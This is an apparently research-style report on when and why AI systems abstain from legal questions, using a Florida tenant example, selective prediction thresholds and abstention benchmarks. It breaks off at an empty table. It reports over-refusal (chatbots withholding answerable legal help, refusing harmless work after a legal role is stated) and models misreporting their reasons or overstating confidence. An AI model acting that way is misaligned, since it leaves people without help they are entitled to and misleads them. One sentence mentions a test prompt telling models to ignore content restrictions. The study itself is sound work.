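# Who Bears the Cost When AI Systems Abstain on Hard Legal Questions

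## What abstention means and why legal questions prompt it

An AI system abstains when it withholds a substantive answer to a question, for whatever reason. Designers build abstention into systems because a wrong answer can do more harm than no answer. A person who relies on a mistaken legal answer can miss a deadline or lose a home. Many people with legal problems have nobody else to ask. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, put the number of civil cases filed in American state courts at about twenty million a year. Roughly three-quarters of them involve at least one self-represented litigant, a party without a lawyer. In New York eviction cases in 2013, 98% of tenants had no lawyer.

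### A tenant with five days

Suppose a Florida tenant without a lawyer receives an eviction summons on a Wednesday. The landlord had earlier left a notice giving the tenant three days to pay the rent or leave, and the tenant believes it demanded more than was due. The tenant asks a chatbot whether the wrong amount is a defense, but doesn't mention Florida or the date of the summons.

Under *Defenses to action for rent or possession; procedure* (2026), a section of the Florida Statutes, this hypothetical tenant has five days to respond, not counting weekends and legal holidays, so the deadline is the following Wednesday. A defective three-day notice is a defense, but to keep it the tenant must, within those five days, either pay the claimed rent into the court's registry or file a motion, with documents, asking the judge to set the amount. A tenant who does neither waives the defense before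 any judge considers it, and the landlord can get an immediate default judgment. Even a good defense may only delay the case, because the court must let the landlord correct the notice before dismissing it.

Now suppose the chatbot replies that it cannot give legal advice and that the tenant should consult a lawyer. The tenant learns nothing new from this reply, because the Pasco County Clerk & Comptroller's *Eviction Summons*, a form from one Florida county, already suggests consulting a lawyer and mentions the Florida Bar's referral service.

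That reply is a refusal, meaning an abstention that leaves the user to find help alone. It would have been a deferral if the chatbot had passed the question to a legal aid lawyer who would deal with it. Computer scientists often use "refusal" for both, and *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query. The difference matters greatly to the tenant. A reply that gives a phone number is still a refusal, since nobody at the other end has agreed to take the question. The fallback is what the tenant does next, whether that is hiring a lawyer, trying legal aid, searching alone or giving up.

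### Three reasons to abstain

Wen and colleagues group the reasons for abstaining under the query, the model's knowledge, and human values. Under their scheme, a system checks whether it can answer the query at all, how confident the model is in its response, and whether responding fits the values its designers have set. It abstains completely if any check fails outright. Any of the three checks could stop the system from answering the tenant.

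The model may be uncertain about the law. The tenant's Florida notice gave three days, but the building might come under the CARES Act, a 2020 federal statute that requires landlords of certain federally assisted or financed housing to give thirty days' notice before they can make a tenant leave. Courts disagree about how far that requirement still applies. If the model gives opposite answers when asked the same question twice, there is good reason for it to abstain.

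A question may also lack the facts needed to answer it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) separates questions whose answer nobody knows from questions that one more detail would settle. In its example of the second kind, a dog owner asks how much of a drug to give at a certain dose per kilogram but leaves out the dog's weight, just as the tenant left out the state. The simple remedy is to ask, and *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a study of tenancy questions in New South Wales, treats asking as a separate response. In its scheme, a system should clarify when a decisive fact is missing, abstain when the request is out of scope or it cannot answer reliably, and refer when the person's circumstances call for more than an automated explanation. *AbstentionBench* would count the clarifying question as an abstention too, though it may last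 only one turn.

The last reason has nothing to do with knowledge. American states prohibit the unauthorized practice of law, which is giving legal services without the license that the law requires. As Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, describe the line, anyone may give general legal information, but only a licensed lawyer may apply the law to a particular person's situation. That Florida recognizes a defective notice as a defense is information. That this tenant's notice is defective, and that the tenant should file a motion by Wednesday, is advice. The provider, the organization that offers the system and sets its refusal policy, may bar the second kind of statement even when the model would get it right. (Wen and colleagues designed their "human values" ground mainly for safety, privacy and requests for opinions,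 so a licensing rule fits it only loosely.)

Policy alone seems able to greatly change how often a model gives legal advice. Escher and colleagues tested 23 chatbots on requests drawn from 65 court cases and found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave legal advice 35.6 percentage points more often than its older Claude Haiku 4.5. Between the two releases, Anthropic had stopped listing legal advice as a hazard in its guidance for the models. The models also differ in size and in other ways, so the policy change may not explain the whole gap.

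The tenant sees much the same sentence whatever the reason for abstaining, but each reason needs a different remedy. Better legal research might fix the first problem and a single question might fix the second, while only the provider or a legislature can remove the third. Some evidence suggests that the reasons also differ inside the models. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) identified a pattern in a model's internal activity for each of the three reasons. Adjusting these patterns could control abstention, and they overlapped only in part. The study covered just two small models, but its finding is consistent with the concern that a confidence score designed to catch doubtful law may fail to detect that a fact is missing.

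### What makes a legal question hard

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) calls law unsettled where reasonable authorities conflict or no controlling authority resolves the point. The CARES Act's thirty-day eviction notice rule is an example. According to the Congressional Research Service's *CARES Act Eviction Notice Requirements* (2026), most courts that have ruled on it hold that the rule outlived the act's temporary eviction moratorium. In *GO HPS LLC v Harris*, a New York judge surveyed the decisions and found the same majority. The Iowa Supreme Court disagreed in 2025 and limited the rule to rent missed during the 120-day moratorium. Courts also differ on whether a landlord may file suit before the thirty days are up. Appeals courts in Washington and Ohio have held that the landlord must wait, and Virginia's has held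 the opposite.

Settled law still varies from place to place. According to the Congressional Research Service, the minimum notice before an eviction ranges from 3 to 120 days, depending on the state and the alleged violation. *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (Zheng, Guha and colleagues, 2025) draws 6,853 yes-or-no questions about housing law from a database covering more than fifty American jurisdictions, and an answer that is correct in one jurisdiction may be wrong in another. A model that isn't told the user's location may assume one. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) tested seven models on 60 short prompts about public rules and services that named no country. When instructed to give a single answer, the models assumed American rules in 74.5% of responses to English prompts and China's rules in 53.3% of responses to Chinese prompts.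 A tenant in Florida who doesn't name a location could well receive the wrong country's law when writing in Chinese, or the wrong state's law when writing in English.

The user may also not know that certain facts matter. The thirty-day rule protects the tenant only if the property takes part in a federal housing program or has a federally backed mortgage, and few tenants have any reason to know how their landlord financed the building. The National Housing Law Project's *Enforcing the CARES Act 30 Notice* (2025), a guide from a tenants' advocacy organization, says that working out whether a particular unit is covered is probably the hardest practical part of using the law. This complication is not rare. When Congress passed the CARES Act, researchers estimated that its moratorium, which applied to the same properties, covered between 28% and 46% of the country's rental units.

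A small experiment suggests that people leave out important facts when they describe a legal problem. In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) showed 16 undergraduates the facts of real Chinese civil cases for two minutes, then had them write from memory to a legal assistant as if they were the plaintiff. The law students included 86.6% of the details that experts had marked as decisive, and the others included 68.1%. The researchers also gave three language models consultations with key facts missing. The models flagged missing facts to the user in only 4.2% to 7.3% of cases and went straight to predicting the verdict in 34.4% to 41.3%.

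Finally, judges have discretion. In Florida, the judge decides how much rent a tenant must deposit when the parties dispute the amount, and the judge or jury decides how much to reduce the rent when a landlord has failed to maintain the home. Practice also varies more than the statutes allow. The National Housing Law Project's *Enforcing the CARES Act 30-Day Eviction Notice Requirement* reports a 2021 poll in which 78% of responding housing advocates had seen courts in their area sometimes or always fail to enforce the thirty-day notice. These are the impressions of one side's advocates, not a count of rulings, but they concern how local judges tend to act, which nobody can learn from the text of the law.

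### Hard for the model, hard for the lawyer

A legal question can be hard for one model and easy for another, even though the law is the same. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) defines difficulty separately for each model. The model attempts a mathematics problem five times, and the problem counts as within its ability if at least one answer is right. The paper tests only mathematics and science, but the same idea applies to legal questions.

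Models and lawyers also find different questions difficult. A Florida housing lawyer knows the five-day deadline, but a model that doesn't know which state the case is in can only guess at it. Summarizing a dozen conflicting rulings on the CARES Act is slow work for the lawyer but fairly routine for a current model. Lou and Shin attribute part of this gap to researchers testing models on questions that legal experts have already edited to remove irrelevant details and make the stage of the case clear. Self-represented people bury the important fact in a long story or leave it out. Drawing out that fact is a large part of a lawyer's job, and *DLawBench* (2026), a set of tests built around multi-turn legal consultation, measures this skill alongside legal reasoning.

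A lawyer may also decide that the client has asked the wrong question. Escher and colleagues had practicing lawyers review chatbot conversations, including some in which a homeowner wanted to stop a foreclosure sale. The chatbots offered ways to stop it, but one reviewer objected that the first task was to understand the owner's finances and whether a delay would do any good. Similarly, the tenant may gain nothing from a defect in the notice if they cannot deposit the rent and have no grounds for disputing the amount. A model can have high confidence in its answer to the question as typed even when the tenant has left out something important.

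### Ten questions and a threshold

The simplest way to use a model's confidence to decide whether it should answer is selective prediction, in which the model answers only when a confidence score passes a threshold. *The Craft of Selective Prediction* (Santosh, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) studied this method on cases from the European Court of Human Rights.

Suppose the tenant and nine others each ask one question. If the system answered all ten, it would get seven right and three wrong, an error rate of 30%. The provider sets a threshold, the confidence level below which the system abstains, and the system's confidence falls below it on three questions. The system would have answered two of those wrong and one right, so it gets one wrong among the seven it answers. Its coverage, the share of questions it answers, is 70%. Its selective risk, the error rate on the questions it answers,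 is one in seven, or about 14%.

The provider can truthfully report that it has halved its error rate, but three people now have no answer. Two of them avoided a wrong answer, which helps them a good deal if they would have acted on it. The third lost a correct answer because of over-refusal, which means declining a question the system could have answered properly. When the system abstains, nobody can tell which of the three would have received the correct answer. The system also still gave one wrong answer, with a high score.

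How well this works depends on the confidence scores. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is correct, so that it is right about eight times in ten when its score is 80%. Selective prediction, as Santosh and colleagues point out, relies on relative confidence. A system that overstates every score by the same margin can therefore still drop the right three questions, but it will make more errors than its provider expects.

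The method fits the tenant's case poorly in two ways. Santosh and colleagues have in mind a system that defers uncertain cases to humans for inspection, but most people who ask a chatbot have no one to review their case. The method also answers or declines each question as a whole, while the tenant's message has an easy part and a hard part. The statute gives the deadline and the deposit rule, but whether the defense will succeed is uncertain. A blanket refusal would therefore withhold information the tenant needs before Wednesday. Taranukhin and Shwartz compared hand-written sample answers and found that broad refusals avoided unsupported claims but also withheld procedural information that the law clearly supported. They prefer an answer that gives the supported part, states its conditions and asks for missing information. Wen and colleagues use the term "partial abstention" for a mixture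 of answering and declining.

### Who can carry a cost

The tenant can lose by acting on a wrong answer or by missing the deadline while lacking an answer. In *Commit or Abstain?*, a study of whether models decline to cite a case when the correct one is unavailable, Demir (2026) observes that a needless abstention means an extra lookup for a lawyer. That is a fair estimate for a lawyer, but the tenant may have nowhere to look and could lose the home.

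A provider that gives a wrong answer may face a lawsuit if it owes the user a duty of care, a legal obligation to act with reasonable care toward someone who could be harmed. Refusing does the provider little harm beyond annoying some customers, whereas deferral means paying people to take the questions. Some of the people a chatbot turns away go to legal aid organizations, which must find the staff time to help them. Bad answers create work for courts when, as Demir describes, someone has to check a false citation and a judge has to hold a hearing about it. Missing answers may also create work for courts when a tenant arrives with no idea what to file. The landlord, as the opposing party, might spend money fighting a worthless defense that a chatbot encouraged, or might gain from an abstention if the tenant gives up and the court enters a default judgment.

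An error rate measured on the seven answered questions leaves out the cost of the three unanswered ones. The central question is who bears that cost, and whether a refusal policy could share it more fairly.

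## How a confidence threshold sorts legal cases

The ten-question example took the confidence scores and the threshold as given. A real provider has to choose how to obtain the scores and where to set the threshold, and both choices affect how many people go without an answer. Researchers have studied this problem since the 1950s, and *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) extended the work to modern neural networks.

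The design has two parts. A classifier takes a case and produces an answer with a confidence score. A selection function then compares the score with the threshold and outputs 1 if the system should give the answer or 0 if it should abstain. The mathematics doesn't specify whether a 0 leads to a deferral or a refusal. Moving the threshold changes who receives an answer without improving any of the answers.

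### The risk-coverage curve

Suppose a system receives n cases. Let gᵢ be 1 if the system answers case i and 0 if it abstains, and let eᵢ be 1 if its answer to that case is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then:

Coverage = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) ÷ n

Selective risk = (e₁g₁ + e₂g₂ + … + eₙgₙ) ÷ (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

In the ten-question example, coverage is 7/10 and selective risk is 1/7. Selective risk excludes the unanswered questions because their g is 0, so it is the same whether the system would have got them right or wrong. A system that answered one question correctly and declined a thousand others would have a selective risk of zero.

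Each threshold gives one value for coverage and one for risk, and plotting these pairs for every threshold produces the risk-coverage curve. Suppose ten answers, ranked from the highest confidence score to the lowest, are right, wrong, right, right, right, right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Answering all ten questions gives a risk of 30%, and dropping the last three lowers it to 14%. Stricter thresholds then raise the risk, to 25% for the top four answers and 50% for the top two, because the second-ranked answer is wrong. With a perfect ranking, the three wrong answers would have come last, and the system could have answered seven questions with no errors. Santosh and colleagues compare systems by the area under the risk-coverage curve, where a smaller area is better.

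The simplest confidence score is the probability a classifier assigns to its most likely answer. Another method, which takes more computation, runs the same case many times with random parts of the network switched off and measures how much the output varies. With a chatbot, a provider can ask the same question ten times and measure how much the answers differ in meaning.

Asking the chatbot how sure it is takes less effort, but can work badly. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) gave three chatbots 60 problems in Indian contract law and asked for a verdict and a confidence score from 1 to 10. Meta AI gave a wrong verdict with a score of at least 9 on 31.7% of the problems, Perplexity on 15.0% and ChatGPT on 6.7%. A threshold of 9 would have let all of those errors through. The prompt required a definite verdict from the standpoint of a Supreme Court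 judge, which may have raised the scores.

Demir shows that a usable score lets a provider adjust the balance between wrong answers and needless abstentions. The test gave ten models a passage from an American court opinion and asked which of several holdings (statements of what an earlier case decided) belonged in a gap. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, none of the listed holdings was correct. Six ordinary language models still picked one in 38% to 86% of those items. These six returned only their choice, so each had a fixed balance between the two errors. The other four returned a probability for every option, including "none of these", so a user could change the balance by moving a threshold. The most cautious of the four, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30% of the items with no correct option, but it also abstained on 26% of the items that had one.

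### Setting a threshold for a target error rate

Suppose a provider wants no more than 5% of the answers it gives to be wrong. It can't just choose the threshold that produced a 5% error rate on past cases, because it may have been lucky with them. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) describes a way to allow for luck.

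The provider collects a calibration set, a batch of cases that have known answers and resemble those the system will handle later, and runs the model on them. For each candidate threshold, it counts how many cases the system would have answered and how many of those answers were wrong. From these counts it calculates an upper confidence bound, roughly the highest error rate that the counts don't rule out. It then chooses the threshold at which the system answers the most cases while the bound stays at or below 5%. If no threshold qualifies, the procedure reports that the target is unattainable. This method, too, relies only on how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones.

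One standard bound, named after the statisticians Clopper and Pearson, works as follows. If the system answered n cases and got k wrong, the bound is the error rate b at which k or fewer errors would turn up only 5% of the time. Ten errors in 200 answers is an observed rate of 5%, but the bound is about 8.4%, so the provider would need a stricter threshold. When there are no errors at all, the formula is short:

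b = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the system answers all 25 cases correctly, the upper bound on its error rate is about 11%. It needs 59 correct answers with no errors to bring the bound below 5%.

This is why rare types of case are hard to certify. Suppose 2% of the questions a housing chatbot receives are about mobile home parks. A calibration set of 1,000 questions would contain about 20 of them, and even if the system answered all 20 correctly, the upper bound on its error rate would be 14%. The provider would need around 3,000 questions to have a chance of certifying a 5% error rate for mobile homes, and someone who knows the law would have to mark the answers. Testing many thresholds on the same cases makes certification harder still, because it raises the chance that one passes by luck, and the strict version of the method therefore requires more certainty for each.

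A provider could avoid this by certifying one threshold for all questions, but the guarantee would then hold only on average. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested a single threshold on general multiple-choice questions and found that the error rate exceeded the set limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix of questions changed. Using separate thresholds for groups of questions removed the violations on one of their two tests for the two stronger models, but the share of questions those models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. The method also left out any group with fewer than 30 calibration examples.

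### How much abstention a target requires

The lower the target error rate, the fewer questions a system can answer. OpenChat-3.5, one of the models Dong and Shinnou tested, got 18% of a set of common-sense questions wrong when it answered them all. It answered 94% of them with a target of 15%, 84% with a target of 10%, and 66% with a target of 5%. A weaker model, which got 41% wrong, could not meet the 5% target in any of 100 trials.

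Some of this abstention is unavoidable whatever the method. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum:

Minimum share of abstentions = (base error rate − target) ÷ (1 − target)

The base error rate is the share of cases the model would get wrong if it answered everything. A model with a base error rate of 30% must abstain on at least 22% of cases to reach a 10% error rate on the cases it answers. It can stay at that minimum only if it would have got every declined case wrong. In practice, some correct answers also score below the threshold, so the system has to abstain more often to remove the same number of errors. Abstentions above the minimum therefore partly reflect how poorly the scores rank cases, and the people harmed by poor ranking include those whose questions the system could have answered correctly.

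The guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the calibration set. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another. The system missed its target error rate in 14 of the 16 transfers where the model's base error rate on the new dataset exceeded that target. A threshold set on Florida eviction questions would not guarantee the error rate on Iowa questions, or on Florida questions after the legislature amended the statute.

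A provider can also choose a threshold by weighing the harm from an error against the harm from an abstention, but Geifman and El-Yaniv point out that these harms are often hard to quantify.

### The first systematic legal study

Santosh and colleagues were the first to systematically study selective prediction on legal cases. They used about 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. In the hardest of three tasks, a model predicted from the facts of a case which of 14 Convention articles the Court had found the state violated. In an easier task, the input also included the articles the applicant claimed the state had violated. In the easiest, the model only had to identify which articles the applicant had cited.

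The researchers tested 80 configurations on each task, combining five language models, four training methods and four ways of scoring confidence. The models were small text classifiers, not chatbots. The largest was the most accurate, but on the two harder tasks it was overconfident, giving high scores to wrong answers. If a provider switches to a more accurate model, its confidence threshold may therefore catch errors less well.

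Running each case repeatedly with parts of the network switched off gave better confidence scores than the top probability, but took more computing. A training method that penalizes confident errors also helped without reducing accuracy, though it helped less with articles that rarely appear in the data. Five of the 14 articles were in the rarest group, each violated in fewer than 1% of the training cases. The largest model's confidence scores were poor on these articles too. Models trained on more of the Court's own documents early on ranked their answers less reliably. The researchers suspect these models learned incidental patterns in the Court's writing.

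Each article had its own threshold, so a system could answer on one article and abstain on another in the same case. A similar design for partial abstention would suit the Florida tenant's question.

### A test with a target

The measures that Santosh and colleagues used average over the whole risk-coverage curve, so they don't show how many cases a system would abstain on to meet a particular target. Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, reports these figures for 1,000 cases from the same court. Saka works for JudicialMind, a legal AI company, and recommends building systems of the kind tested, so the author has a commercial interest in the conclusion. But the paper also reports several results that count against such systems.

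The task, simpler than before, was to predict from the facts whether the Court had found at least one violation. The Court had found one in 89.8% of the 1,000 cases. To test the language models, Saka sampled 200 cases, half with a violation and half without. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each read the facts and gave an overall probability of a violation and a score for every paragraph. For comparison, Saka built a word-frequency scorer, a simple statistical model that learned from 9,000 other cases which words tend to go with a violation.

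The language models had almost no advantage over the word-frequency scorer in ranking cases. In random pairs of one case with a violation and one without, GPT-5.5 gave the case with the violation a higher score 85% of the time and Opus 83% of the time. The word-frequency scorer did so 83% to 84% of the time, and the margins of error overlapped.

Saka also tried to improve the scores by combining the paragraph scores with standard formulas for weighing evidence, but the results could be badly wrong. In one case, an elderly man had asked his country's courts to recognize him as a child's father, and they rejected the claim as too late. Opus put the probability of a violation at 70%, and the Court did find one. One formula combined Opus's nine paragraph scores into a probability of 12%, because it started from the 89.8% rate of violations and treated any paragraph that scored below that rate,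 even one scored at 70%, as evidence against a violation. A system relying on the formula would have answered "no violation" with 88% confidence, enough to pass many thresholds.

The main test scored all 1,000 cases with the word-frequency scorer, without a language model. Saka adjusted the scores, set separate thresholds for the two possible answers, and required an upper confidence bound on the error rate to stay within the limit. The untuned baseline had none of these safeguards. Saka repeated the test on 200 random splits, each time using half the cases to set the thresholds and the other half to check them.

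| Target accuracy | System | Cases decided | Accuracy on decided cases | Would-be errors sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Untuned | 29.1% | 85.9% | 72.1% |
| 95% | Tuned | 14.0% | 96.8% | 96.3% |
| 90% | Untuned | 52.0% | 85.4% | 51.9% |
| 90% | Tuned | 19.6% | 96.2% | 92.5% |

The tuned system met the 95% accuracy target by deciding 14% of the cases and sending 86% to a human. The untuned system decided twice as many and fell well short of the target. With a 90% target, the tuned system still decided fewer than 20% of cases. It was far more accurate than that target required, which suggests that it was sending humans many cases it could have decided.

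### How many of the reviewed cases the system had right

The published rates allow a rough estimate of how many reviewed cases the system would have decided correctly. Per 1,000 cases, the tuned system at the 95% target decided 140 and sent 860 to review. About 5 of its decisions were wrong, which is 3.7% of the errors it would have made if it had decided every case. That implies about 135 errors in total, with about 130 among the 860 reviewed cases. The system would have got the other 730 or so right. Saka doesn't report this estimate, which is based on rounded figures.

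On this estimate, the system withheld between five and six correct answers for every error it caught. In a law firm, lawyers would have to spend time confirming the 730 correct answers. If a public chatbot with no lawyer reviewing its answers had the same results, it would refuse correct answers to 730 people.

Kotte's formula puts the unavoidable minimum at about 90 abstentions per 1,000 cases, given a base error rate of about 13.5%, a limit of 5% and perfect ranking. The tuned system abstained on 860. Imperfect ranking, the safety margin in the upper bound and the separate limit for each answer probably all contribute to the gap, but the published figures don't show how much each one adds.

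The mix of cases makes the accuracy figures look better than they are. A rule that always answered "violation" would be right in 89.8% of cases and would never abstain. The untuned system did worse than that on the cases it decided. The tuned system did 7 percentage points better, but only on about one case in seven. However, the rule gets every case without a violation wrong, and Saka set separate thresholds partly to protect those cases.

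The tuned system broke its error limit in 46% of splits for cases without a violation, compared with only 1.5% for cases with one. Saka attributes the higher rate to the small number of cases without a violation. Half of the dataset contains about 51 of them (Saka's figure is around 75), and even with no errors on 51 cases, the upper bound on the error rate is 5.7%, above the limit.

A shortage of cases should make a strict procedure abstain more often, not exceed its error limit, so it doesn't fully explain the failures. Some thresholds may have passed by luck because the search tried so many. The system may also have decided so few of these cases in each test half that a single error would break the limit. Whatever the reason, a provider could not honestly promise 95% accuracy to people in the rare group on this evidence.

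### Decided cases and people who need advice

Both studies asked a model to classify cases that the Court had already decided, using facts from the Court's own judgments, whereas a person asking for advice has only their own account. Santosh and colleagues stress that classifying decided cases is not prediction, because the Court often doesn't finalize its statement of the facts until it knows the outcome. The way it presents those facts can then reveal the outcome. According to *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (2022), the Court may emphasize the failures of national authorities when it finds a violation and their efforts when it doesn't. It may also highlight particular facts to show that a case resembles an earlier one.

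Decided cases are also an unusual selection. The European Court of Human Rights disposed of 38,573 applications in 2025, but only 7,011 of them (18%) ended in a judgment, according to its *Analysis of statistics 2025* (2026). It declared the rest inadmissible or struck them out, a few after a settlement. In the first ten months of 2026, 14% reached a judgment, according to the Court's *Statistics 1/1-31/10/2026* (2026).

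Violations are common only among the cases that reach judgment. The Council of Europe's *The European Court of Human Rights publishes its annual report* counts 914 judgments in 2025, of which 816, or 89%, found a violation. Someone deciding whether to apply first needs to know whether the Court will accept the application. A model trained only on judgments has seen no examples of rejected applications, and its high rate of "violation" answers would mislead most applicants.

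A threshold can also fail when users leave out facts, as undergraduates did in the *LexPilot* experiment. If the model gives a high score to an answer based on an incomplete story, a stricter threshold won't catch the resulting error. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), a study of systems that rank options and decide when to intervene, reports more generally that adjusting the threshold doesn't fix a system whose confidence signal doesn't match the real source of its errors.

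Finally, someone has to decide which answers in a calibration set are right. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026), a study of systems that turn ordinary questions into database queries, notes that several methods for limiting errors take these labels from a reference answer or a judge and treat them as given. For the human rights cases, the label is the Court's ruling. No court will rule on most of the questions people ask a chatbot, such as whether a tenant with little money should deposit the disputed rent or spend it on moving out. A provider would have to ask lawyers to mark the answers, and lawyers may disagree. A guaranteed error rate of 5% would then mean that the system disagreed with those lawyers no more than 5% of the time.

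## How language models decline legal questions in practice

Software outside the model applies the thresholds described so far by comparing a score with a cutoff. An ordinary chatbot usually has no such software. It abstains by writing a sentence such as "I can't advise on your case", which it generates word by word, like any other. Whether it abstains depends on its training, the wording of the question, and the system prompt (standing instructions that a provider places before the user's message).

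None of these is a measure of how likely an answer is to be right. Training could still have taught a chatbot to abstain when it would probably be wrong, but most tests so far suggest that chatbots' abstentions track uncertainty poorly.

### What training does to abstention

Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench from 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. They made some of these by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. They used another language model to label each response as an abstention or not, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time. The main score is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains.

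One study tested 20 models and found that they almost always abstained on one set of questions that nobody can answer, but almost never on a set of medical cases with patient details missing. A Florida tenant who asks a legal question without naming the state is likewise leaving out information the model needs. Model size made almost no difference, even between versions of Llama with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

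Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, did worse. The researchers compared two of them with the models they were built from and found that reasoning training lowered abstention performance by 24% on average. The working often expressed doubt that the final answer left out. This is probably because this kind of training rewards correct final answers but doesn't reward admitting that a question has no answer. Two models are a small sample, however, and results for OpenAI's o1 at different levels of reasoning effort were mixed.

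Earlier stages of training also affect abstention. In Tülu 3, a series of open models published at each stage of training, learning from example conversations generally improved abstention but sharply reduced it when a question lacked a necessary fact. The researchers suspect this happened because few of the examples had such a gap.

The models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and 2025. Demir's October 2026 test of legal citations includes newer models and suggests some progress. Of its six chat-style models, the older GPT-4o-mini most often picked a holding when none of the options was correct, and the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash did so least often. All six abstained needlessly on fewer than 8% of the items that had a correct option, so their main fault was answering when they should have abstained.

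A provider can change how often a model abstains without retraining it. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt describing the situations in which a model should not answer. Models given this prompt abstained more often, with little increase in needless abstentions. The researchers doubt that the prompt improved the models' reasoning about uncertainty.

### Writing the threshold into the prompt

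A provider could also try stating a confidence threshold in the prompt, as Adam Tauman Kalai and three co-authors proposed for tests of language models. For example, the prompt might give an abstention 75% of the credit for a correct answer, so that answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested whether models follow a stated threshold for abstaining, using 500 short factual questions and 12 versions of four small open models. With a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same change also lowered abstention slightly.

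With the added line, abstention was already so high that it had little room to rise. But the threshold also had little effect on four other models, which abstained on 38% to 66% of questions. Other wording changes had large effects. Asking for a brief reply at the 75% threshold cut abstention to 9%, while permitting the model to abstain without giving a threshold produced 55% abstention.

Moon also tested a system in which the model answered every question, then judged whether its answer was correct, and a separate program withheld answers whose adjusted probability fell below a threshold. At a threshold of 50%, this system answered 46% of the questions with 71% accuracy, while the models told they could reply "I abstain" answered 7% with 82% accuracy.

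That is roughly 330 correct and 130 wrong answers per 1,000 questions for the external threshold, and 57 correct and 13 wrong for the instruction. Compared with the threshold, the instruction prevented about 120 errors and withheld about 270 correct answers. But the external threshold needed marked answers to similar questions. When Moon adjusted the probabilities using one set of questions and applied the adjustment to another, the threshold sometimes did worse than the instruction.

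Larger models may follow a stated threshold better. Kalai and his co-authors found that four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, stated a penalty for errors instead. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ points. Answering is worthwhile only if the probability of being right is at least:

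λ ÷ (1 + λ)

A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 10 gives 91%, and a penalty of 100 gives 99%. The higher penalties are the realistic ones for a tenant who could lose a home by relying on a wrong answer.

The researchers varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 on three sets of mathematics, science and general expert questions. The models still answered almost every question, even when told to use their own confidence to decide whether to answer. When the researchers afterwards applied the formula to the models' stated confidence, all ten models did better on the hardest set. With penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-nano's average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.69 to almost zero. Never answering would have scored zero. No model scored above zero, partly because they overstated their confidence. For Gemini 3 Flash, the average gap between stated confidence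 and actual accuracy was about 50 percentage points.

### When the offer of an abstention causes one

A model may abstain because of how the prompt offers that option. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three models 1,000 true-or-false logic questions that all had definite answers. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points. Using an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" instead of "Unknown" had nearly the same effect. Adding "Unknown" to multiple-choice questions with four options made little difference.

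The researchers then removed the option to abstain and asked the models the skipped questions again. The models got about 66% right. Guessing would have gotten 50% right, so the models may have known the answers to only about a third of these questions and guessed the rest. So some of the abstentions probably reflected real uncertainty, but a substantial share did not.

The models' explanations were also unreliable. When they were asked why they had abstained, at least 94.6% of their explanations were that the question was objectively unanswerable, although every question had an answer. A tenant who reads that a question "cannot be determined" therefore has little reason to take the statement at face value.

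### Legal roles and criminal cases

Language models refuse some legal work because it resembles harmful requests. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models of the kind a court or law firm might run on its own computers to keep case files confidential. They gave the models 1,000 harmless prompts on violent, sexual, illegal and similar subjects. Each prompt came either alone or after a sentence such as "I am a defense lawyer" or "I am legal counsel working for a national supreme court". They adapted the latter from prompts used at a real supreme court.

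In English, stating a legal role made refusals 2 to 20 times as frequent for every model except Qwen 3. Qwen 3 refused only 21 of the 1,000 prompts without a role, and its refusal rate changed little when one was added. Two of the models refused more often when the prompt politely stated a legal role than when it explicitly told them to ignore content restrictions.

The effect also varied by language. Averaged over the five subjects, the supreme court sentence raised the refusal rate of Apertus, a Swiss model, from 1.6% to 25% in French but only from 2% to 3.8% in German. The researchers checked the German replies by hand and confirmed that the model was complying.

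They then asked the models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of facts in Swiss criminal judgments. The table gives the refusal rate without the supreme court sentence, then with it.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Apertus 8B | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
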